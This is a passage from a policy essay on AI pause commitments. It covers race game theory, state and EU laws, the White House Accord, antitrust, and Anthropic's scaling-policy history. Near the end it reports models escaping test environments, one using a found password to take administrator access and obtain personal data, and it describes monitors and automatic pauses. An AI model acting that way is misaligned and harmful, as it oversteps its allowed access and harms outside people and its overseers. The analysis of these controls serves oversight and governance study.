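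Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing, and they cite open letters and opinion polls. These show what many researchers and citizens think, but they are weaker evidence of what a government would do if it believed its main adversary was about to win. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

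### Telling the games apart

We can tell which game a developer is in by asking what its rival would do if it were certain the developer would pace, and what it would do if it were certain the developer would race.

| If the rival is sure of pacing, it | If the rival is sure of racing, it | A commitment that suits the case |
|---|---|---|
| races | races | An enforceable common rule, or a promise to match the rival |
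| paces | races | A visible promise to pace, or a common start date |
| paces | paces | None needed to restrain the rival |
| races | paces | A common rule, since whoever binds itself to race first gains |

Fudenberg and Koh note that several leaders of American AI companies backed the idea of pacing in September 2026. Their support doesn't show which version of the racing game their companies are playing, because in both versions each developer prefers pacing together (a payoff of 4) to racing together (a payoff of 2) and would make the same statements of support.

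A developer's attitude to penalties is more informative. In the coordination game, a developer has little to fear from a penalty that applies only while its rivals are pacing, because it wouldn't want to race then. If it supports a joint pledge but opposes any penalty for racing alone, it may expect to gain from racing alone. It could also have an innocent reason, such as a fear that the assessor will make mistakes. Offering a better appeals process would help to show which explanation is right.

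Market evidence is also relevant here. If customers and insurers abandon a company that releases a model without the safeguards its competitors use, racing alone is less profitable. If the company gains customers and keeps them, the original racing game is probably the better description. Investigators should also find out how long companies use new models internally before rivals learn about them, because a long lag can make pacing fail where it would otherwise last.

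The most direct evidence would come from a temporary pause by one developer. Its rivals might start extra training runs, release models sooner or recruit its staff, or they might postpone their own plans. Observers would need to know what rivals had planned before the pause, since a rival that releases a model during it may have set the date months earlier. They would also need to know whether rivals expected the pause to last, because a developer willing to slow down alongside a committed competitor has little reason to stop for one that will resume work in two weeks.

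## What makes a threshold binding

A rival deciding whether to match a developer's pause, or a legislature deciding whether to shelve a bill, needs a reason to think the pause will last. A penalty for breaking the promise provides that reason only if someone can detect a breach, punish it, and prevent the developer from rewriting the promise first. The table ranks the main ways to bind a developer roughly from weakest to strongest.

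| Means | Who can observe a breach | Who can punish it | What a breach costs | Who can rewrite the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Staff, and outsiders as far as the company reports its tests | Customers, employees, the press | Reputation | The company |
| Board rule | Directors, if managers inform them | Directors | Managers' jobs or bonuses | The board |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, within its access | Nobody directly, though the evaluator can publish or resign | Reputation, on better evidence | The company, by ending the arrangement |
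| Contract or bond | The other party or an agreed assessor | A court or escrow agent | The agreed sum | Both parties together |
| Consumer-protection law | Investigators who can demand documents | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Orders about future conduct, sometimes fines | The company, for the future |
| Statute | Whoever the statute lets inspect | The attorney general or regulator it names | The statutory penalty | The legislature, and often the company too |

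The ranking is loose, because a $300 million bond can restrain a company more than a statute with a $1 million fine.

Outside evaluators raise the chance of detection without adding a penalty. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies give organisations such as METR lasting, employee-like access to their systems. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and that Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But METR cannot fine a company or restrict its business, as a bank supervisor's agency can. In the earlier example, where an early release earns $500 million and the fine is $1 billion, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 60 percent makes the breach unprofitable. If the only penalty is embarrassment, the same increase might not change the company's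 decision.

A contract can supply the penalty, but the other party can waive it. Suppose a developer would gain 100 by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, but would owe a hospital chain 150 for doing so. The hospitals would also gain 20 from the early release. Both sides do better by cancelling the penalty than by delaying the release, so they cancel it, and the people at risk from the model have no say. The penalty should therefore be owed to someone who doesn't want the model early, such as a public-health fund.

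### When rivals can't quite see the commitment

Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that a commitment can lose its strategic value if rivals observe it with even a slight chance of error. The result applies when the committed party would prefer to act differently once its rival has responded. In the following game, A prefers to race if B paces, and B prefers to match whatever A does.

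| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose A moves first and cannot change its choice. If B sees that choice perfectly, A paces, B follows, and each gets 4. Now suppose B relies on a report that is wrong 5 percent of the time. If B is certain that A will pace, it dismisses any report of racing as a mistake and paces regardless. But then A can race and get 5, so B was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither company randomises is for both to race, as it would be if A could not commit.

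Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that such games also have an equilibrium in which players randomize, and that its outcome is close to the fully observed one when errors are rare. They argued that this is the equilibrium to expect. In the example, A paces most of the time, and B sometimes races after a report that A is racing, just often enough that A gains nothing by racing.

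| Chance that the report is wrong | How often A paces | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 3.99 |
| 5% | 97% | 3.92 |
| 20% | 89% | 3.50 |

This equilibrium disappears when the error rate is above about 29 percent. Giovanni Maggi (1999) found that private information can also restore the value of commitment. If the first mover has private information that affects its choice, its rival can't be certain what it has done and has reason to take reports seriously. This fits an AI developer, which knows things about its models that rivals don't. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2000) tested a game similar to Bagwell's in the laboratory, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

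Bagwell's result is therefore a good reason to prefer a penalty that doesn't depend on what rivals see, but a weak reason to give up on commitment. If a regulator reliably fines A more than 1 for racing, A prefers to pace whenever B paces, and pacing together becomes an equilibrium whatever reports B receives. A fine above 2 also rules out mutual racing. B still has to know about the fine, but anyone can read a statute, while a training run may stay secret for as long as the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

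### Voluntary pledges with a sanction

Companies might also choose whether to accept a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this arrangement with sanctions on all risky development.

In the model, companies meet in pairs and race for a large prize. Safe development costs more than unsafe development, which is 1.5 times as fast in the main example. A company that wins by unsafe development may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Two unsafe companies win prizes 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so taking the risk is better for the pair if the chance of disaster is below one third. But companies copy whoever is doing well, which leads them to develop unsafely whenever that chance is below about 78 percent.

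Before each race, the companies can agree to develop safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. If one signs and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A company that refuses to sign isn't punished, but partners who would have signed then develop unsafely too.

| Chance of disaster | Better for the pair | What spreads without sanctions | What spreads with pledges |
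|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Openly unsafe companies that refuse to sign |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | At first, companies that sign, comply and punish cheats; at higher risks, safe companies that don't sign |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe companies that don't sign |

When punishment is severe and the punisher loses little by imposing it, sanctions that apply to every company suppress risk-taking even where it benefits both companies. Voluntary pledges avoid this problem without requiring regulators to know the risk in advance. Pledges still need sanctions, because companies that sign and then cheat can survive when punishing them is inefficient. In the main example, punishment slows a cheating company from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of an honest company. Few real penalties are that severe, and in the model the other company always notices the cheating.

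A larger difficulty for AI policy is that disasters in this model harm only the company that took the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Two unsafe companies then earn 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 for every 1 that two safe companies earn. If a disaster also does other people harm worth more than about a ninth of the prize, safe development is better overall, but the companies would still refuse to sign and nobody would punish them. Freedom to stay out, which is an advantage when companies bear their own risks, exempts the companies that most need restraint when most of the harm falls on others.

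### What the statutes enforce

American states have mostly chosen to enforce companies' own policies. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its danger thresholds. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes materially false statements about following it, faces a civil penalty.

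The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that ban with less strict duties, close to California's.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the government-technology supplier Carahsoft. It adds a yearly audit in which an independent third party checks whether the company has complied with the framework requirements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this audit as the main difference from the other two states' laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

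The European Union's AI Act goes further in substance. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and mitigate the risks. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this category. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Each signatory writes a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the model meets them.

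| Law | Must a company follow its own policy? | Does the law set the danger level? | Can the company change its policy? | Largest fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes, with published reasons | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | No | Yes, with published reasons | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
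| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | No | Yes, with published reasons | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, if it signed the code | No, but it must mitigate systemic risk | Yes, but the duty to mitigate remains | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

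None of these laws specifies a capability at which every developer must stop. The three state laws punish a company for breaking its policy but allow it to adopt a weaker one. According to Skadden, the Illinois law requires the company to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. California has the same rule. A developer whose model has just crossed the biological threshold in its policy could therefore raise the threshold, explain why, and comply with the new policy. Neither state requires anyone else to accept the explanation, so these laws bind companies only weakly.

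The European duty is harder to escape, because a company that relaxes its policy must still mitigate the risk. How much mitigation the duty requires depends largely on what the European Commission, which enforces it, considers adequate.

The fines differ greatly too. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would deter only a company that stood to gain less than $1 million from the breach. A 3 percent fine on a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, or $60 million on average if the chance of paying is one in ten. The state fines could add up if a court counted several violations, and a finding of breach could also help people who sue the company over an accident.

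Outsiders may struggle to prove a breach, because a company can leave details out of what it publishes. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws, while California allows some employees to sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. If an attorney general decides not to act, a member of the public has little recourse under any of the three states' laws.

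### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord specifies no test result that would require a company to delay a model.

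The accord's wording is looser than a contract's. It expresses the signatories' belief that each company "should" implement the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, objects that nobody can prove such a statement false, and that "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. This reading is slightly too harsh. According to the longer extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord also describes the companies as "committed to doing this". They would find it hard to deny having made a promise, though they could still argue about what it required.

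The accord has no penalties. According to The National Law Review, it also names no agency to supervise compliance, sets no standards for the auditors' independence, and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. It doesn't explain what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called such voluntary commitments "laughably toothless" in an interview for WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026).

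But a public promise can have legal consequences even if its authors call it voluntary. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, an article about similar White House pledges from 2023, argues that the FTC could enforce those pledges on this basis and that states have almost identical powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports the same argument about the 2026 accord.

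Consumer-protection law is better at punishing lies about a threshold than at keeping the threshold in place. A deception case ordinarily requires a material claim, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, as the International Center for Law & Economics explains in comments on another FTC proposal. The FTC would have a strong case if a company advertised that an independent auditor had tested its controls when it had never hired one. If the company has an auditor but its controls fail, the FTC would have to show that they were never "robust", a word the accord doesn't define. If the company openly announces that it will stop using auditors, it is no longer misleading anyone about what it will do.

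The penalty for a first offence is also modest. The FTC usually obtains an order about the company's future conduct and can seek fines if the company violates it. The agency's willingness to use its powers may matter more. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Khan doubts that an administration so friendly with the companies' leaders will pursue the companies seriously.

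The Cato Institute defends the accord's flexibility because companies can adapt their controls as models change and choose expert auditors without waiting for the government to license them. Audits may reveal a faulty process before it causes harm, and if an accident happens anyway, they could help a court distinguish negligence from bad luck. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement for effective controls and independent tests could stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

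That is a good argument for letting the tests change, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide whether to follow them. A law could require companies to have an audit and publish its conclusion, while letting auditors update the methods. The accord itself suggests that legislation may eventually make sense.

Cato also warns that because nobody has defined what sanctions the government may impose, officials could punish a company they dislike and ignore a similar failure elsewhere. A company that can't predict the penalty has less reason to comply, and outsiders have less reason to rely on its commitment. The accord also doesn't cover new developers that never signed it, unless courts treat the accord's practices as the industry's standard of care.

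### Why a joint slowdown raises antitrust questions

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable common rule. If the government won't provide one, the companies could try to write it themselves, but American antitrust law may forbid that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to limit output, which is a classic violation.

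Whether the agreement is legal depends largely on how the court classifies it. If the court considers it a "naked" restriction, with no purpose except to limit competition, the agreement is illegal regardless of its effects, and a safety justification is unlikely to change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court weighs its benefits against its harms. Companies that jointly pay for safety research while each sets its own timetable are therefore in a much better legal position than companies that agree to train their next models more slowly.

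The legal suspicion has an economic basis, because companies that wanted a cartel would make the same safety argument as companies whose delay reduced the danger. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson has this concern and questions the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development.

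A company that binds itself alone makes no agreement with its rivals, so it largely avoids antitrust risk. A public offer to slow down if competitors do the same could look like an invitation to collude, which the FTC has sometimes treated as unlawful even when no rival accepted it. Promising to match a rival works better than unilateral restraint in several of the racing games, but it may carry more legal risk. Companies can usually lobby together for a law that would slow all of them.

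The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and a venture that notifies the government faces lower damages. Holland & Knight consider this protection only partial for a pacing agreement, which aims to reduce a certain kind of research. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That room may be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but it is unclear whether it extends to a limit on speed.

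An exemption for pacing would have to settle at least these points:

- It should list the permitted limits. Amodei's proposal mentions the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Prices, wages and the division of customers should stay outside the exemption.
- Companies need to verify each other's compliance without learning each other's product plans, for instance through an outside inspector.
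- Protection must extend to lawsuits by private parties, who can claim triple damages, and by the states. A promise from the FTC not to sue would stop neither, so Congress would probably have to act.
- A public body should approve the limits and review them, or the companies could keep a profitable delay after the danger had passed. It should also make sure that the rules don't shut out new competitors.

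The exemption must also last long enough for companies to rely on it. If a new administration could withdraw it and prosecute them for what they had already done, few would sign an agreement. Even a lasting exemption would only permit an agreement, so the companies would still need a way to detect breaches and a penalty for them.

### Why inspectors have less time as computing power grows

Inspectors have to detect a breach while others can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between their models stays the same. But they keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power and needs less time to catch up.

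The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had just stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a secret project. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if its own secret project succeeds, and 1.0 if they race. Inspectors discover a project at an average rate of *m* per month, so they find it within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). After a discovery, the other country resumes development and both end up racing. Cheating doesn't pay if

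3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, which means m × w ≥ 0.383.

The less time inspectors have, the more intensive monitoring has to be. Monitoring at a rate of *m* discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors need a window of at least 6.9 months.

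| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Discoveries per month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, even though neither country has cheated. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, or if computing power doubles every three months, the limit falls to month 10.9. A verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research extends it to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

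In this model, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding a project in time to deter cheating. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. People worried about a catastrophe might reasonably want a much higher detection rate, and requiring one would shorten the agreement further.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close the same six-month gap, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's model concerns countries, but rival companies are often closely matched too, so a pact between them could face the same difficulty.

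Gan chose the payoffs without evidence about what governments value, and the dates are sensitive to them. In the underlying scenario, an immediate race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made a race less dangerous. As a result, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, but in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, yet the leader still finishes first after the scheduled restart.

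The shrinking window depends much less on those choices, since it results from computing power growing while the models stay frozen. Inspections that take ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.6 months. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could also be too slow. A long pause therefore needs either increasingly frequent inspections as computing power grows or a limit on installing new chips.

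## What developers did with their thresholds, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 but still delayed several models over the following months. This history partly tests the theory, because the company had a published pause rule before the withdrawal and relied mostly on its managers' judgement afterwards.

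### The pledge of 2023

The first edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk that somebody would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. The threshold for the second condition was success on 50 percent of a list of tasks. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

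Testers had to count any ability that a model could gain from extra techniques costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost. This rule was meant to find the upper bound on the model's abilities, which is needed to apply a threshold.

Anthropic promised to have certain safeguards ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, including security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. It promised further safeguards before release, including intensive attempts by experts to misuse the model, and it would not release the model until those attempts found no risk of catastrophe. If its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them, it would pause or delay.

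Anthropic also made two smaller promises that mattered later. It promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would never reach one level without having defined the next. It also promised to leave other companies' language models out of the baseline when it measured how much danger its own model added. This avoided the loophole in Meta's "uniquely enable" test, under which the first dangerous release relaxes the threshold for every other developer.

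Anthropic expected its ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", meaning that they would limit what it did. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to British government policy, described the company's whole policy as unilateral and the pause commitment as perhaps its most notable aspect. But the policy provided for regular updates, which Anthropic would write itself. No outsider could fine the company for a breach or veto a revision, so the promise, though public and apparently sincere, was not binding in the sense used here.

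### An amendment that few people noticed

The October edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, opened with the same sentence, so a reader who checked only the summary would have thought that nothing important had changed.

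Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first of its models to need them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, despite promising to. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds were general descriptions, and the company had originally promised detailed tests for warning signs as well.

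The main version history did not mention that the company had removed the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed the removal. A penalty for open breach would not have prevented this, because the company revised the promise and then complied with the revised version. Publication was still valuable, as a journalist could catch the change only because the 2023 text remained available.

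The ASL-3 threshold itself worked roughly as intended. Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from novices building weapons was low, so it applied the stronger protections, in effect treating an inconclusive result as if the threshold had been crossed. The safeguards were ready, so it did not have to pause. More than nine months later, and after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

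### Why Anthropic withdrew the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

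| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and publishes its reasoning |
| What rivals do | Their dangerous models do not excuse Anthropic's | Anthropic follows its stricter recommendations if it is confident that rivals do the same |
| Future tests | Anthropic defines them one level ahead | Anthropic says it cannot yet specify them in detail |
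| Planned safeguards | Requirements | Mostly public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on |

For each danger level, the new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ little for a model that helps novices make known biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself. The difference is large for a model that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. For that model, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe with it, including by stealing the weights. Its own plan consists of ambitious security projects, complete logs of important development work, regular tests of the model's tendencies and a published report. Anthropic says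 it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, one laboratory that slows down alone still achieves a little under a third of what a common rule would. For its restraint to make the world less safe, rivals must speed up considerably, or the restrained company's safety research and influence must be worth more than the danger its restraint removes. Anthropic relies mainly on the second possibility, but it is not a neutral judge of the value of its own research.

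Version 3.0 did add some oversight. Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and aimed to have outsiders review the reports. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.2 then gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. The trust is not an outside enforcer, though managers may find it hard to ignore. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

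### What the old policy achieved, according to Karnofsky

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is his personal defence of it. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding commitment, but says he never regarded a voluntary pause as a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies build safeguards faster, to test rules that governments might adopt, and to help people agree about the dangers. He thinks fear of embarrassment is enough to make companies build safeguards faster.

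Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's defence against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for help with weapons, largely because the policy required strong protection. The filters then had to run cheaply inside Anthropic's products and on partners' platforms. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decide whom to exempt. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A company-wide requirement settled these disagreements, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same standard without something very like the policy.

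He is less sure the effort was worth it. The results for security were also mixed. The ASL-3 requirement led Anthropic to build up its security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes the weights harder to copy. He worries that this emphasis drew attention away from duller improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. Some employees disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by Anthropic's own technical experts.

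Karnofsky had a stake in both policies, and there is no otherwise identical company without a threshold to compare Anthropic with. Still, his testimony about the benefits is fairly credible, because he was arguing for replacing the policy that produced them. It also supports the earlier point that publication can be valuable without a binding commitment. The filters exist because employees took a published target seriously, even though the company could have revised it.

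People at Anthropic generally understood the next level, ASL-4, to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought it reasonably probable that a model would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The deadline had helped people focus at ASL-3, but at ASL-4 they had to choose between wildly ambitious projects and gradual improvements that they knew would fall short. He adds that the policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments.

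In Gan's terms, Anthropic had promised to keep danger below a set level while also intending to keep pace with its rivals, and safety work was too slow for it to do both. A larger penalty for breaking the promise could only have determined which goal it gave up.

Karnofsky would not have chosen the pause. He says that a company may be unable to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that the model is dangerous. He expects outsiders to conclude that a company that stops during that interval is raising a false alarm. He allows that stopping alone to raise the alarm could one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics.

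### What the people who relied on it lost

The case against the rewrite starts from the impression that Anthropic created, as Karnofsky admits. After the 2025 amendment, Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if a company could walk it back without public scrutiny. Anthropic publicly announced the February revision and explained it at length, but people who had acted on the earlier promise could not undo what they had done.

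Some of the people who relied on the pause pledge were probably employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some responsible practice it was known for. He does not say the pause pledge was one of those practices, and nobody has counted the people who joined because of it. An engineer who joined for that reason relied on the company to act in a way it later decided against.

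Legislators may also have relied on companies' policies. One of Karnofsky's aims was for governments to treat these policies as a minimum when they wrote regulations. If companies lower their standards before legislators act, they also lower that minimum.

The damage to later cooperation is harder to observe. In the coordination game, a developer slows down only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will. A fall in confidence from 75 to 60 percent would therefore start a race, even if both companies still preferred to slow down together. Anthropic's rivals have seen it withdraw a promise as the most demanding part approached, and they might reasonably trust its next promise less.

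Karnofsky replies that people should judge a revision on its merits and not treat the old text as sacred. He argues that if every step towards flexibility looks dishonourable, companies will promise less. He says he would have designed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 had he expected that reaction. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change all policies.

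That is a sensible aim, but a policy that Anthropic can rewrite alone does not achieve it, because someone else has to judge whether the reasons for a change are good. Several of Karnofsky's reasons concern evidence, such as the poor quality of tests for dangerous capabilities, and an outside assessor could have examined them. His argument about competitors is different, because they were already an obvious problem in 2023, and he says that the weak prospects for regulation were not new either. An assessor might have approved new tests while asking Anthropic to keep some fixed consequence for failing them.

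### Promises that depend on a rival

Anthropic's current policy applies its strictest standards only if competitors adopt them too. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also taken rivals' conduct into account, in different ways.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before a model at the "High" level is released. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

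Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allowed a model that had reached a misuse threshold to go on general release only after a company body had approved the argument that the model was safe. It also warned that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause starts with restraint and relaxes it after a rival's release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's adds the strictest restraint only once the company is confident about its rivals. If every developer used OpenAI's clause, all of them would keep their safeguards as long as nobody moved first, but if they all used Anthropic's, each could wait indefinitely for the others before adding the strictest restraint. Either clause would be better with an outside judge, because the developer decides for itself whether its rivals have met the condition.

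### Pauses after the summer's incidents

During 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of a model was given an impossible test, found a stored password and gained administrator access to someone else's system. It then changed settings and obtained an individual's personal data. A testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake.

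Anthropic also paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. Axios notes that both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but neither was stopping.

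These pauses were responses to harm that had already occurred, not to a test result. But the incidents led to some new rules that resemble small-scale thresholds. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert its security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and trigger an automatic pause if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Because the pause is automatic, no manager has to decide under pressure to stop the model. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape from a test, ends the task, and then alerts a person.

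Such rules avoid much of the difficulty that Karnofsky describes at ASL-4. Stopping one task for an hour disrupts little, so a company can tolerate many false alarms and has little reason to explain away a real one, whereas stopping the whole company for a year gives everyone involved a reason to dispute the result that triggered it.

### What Anthropic delayed in the autumn

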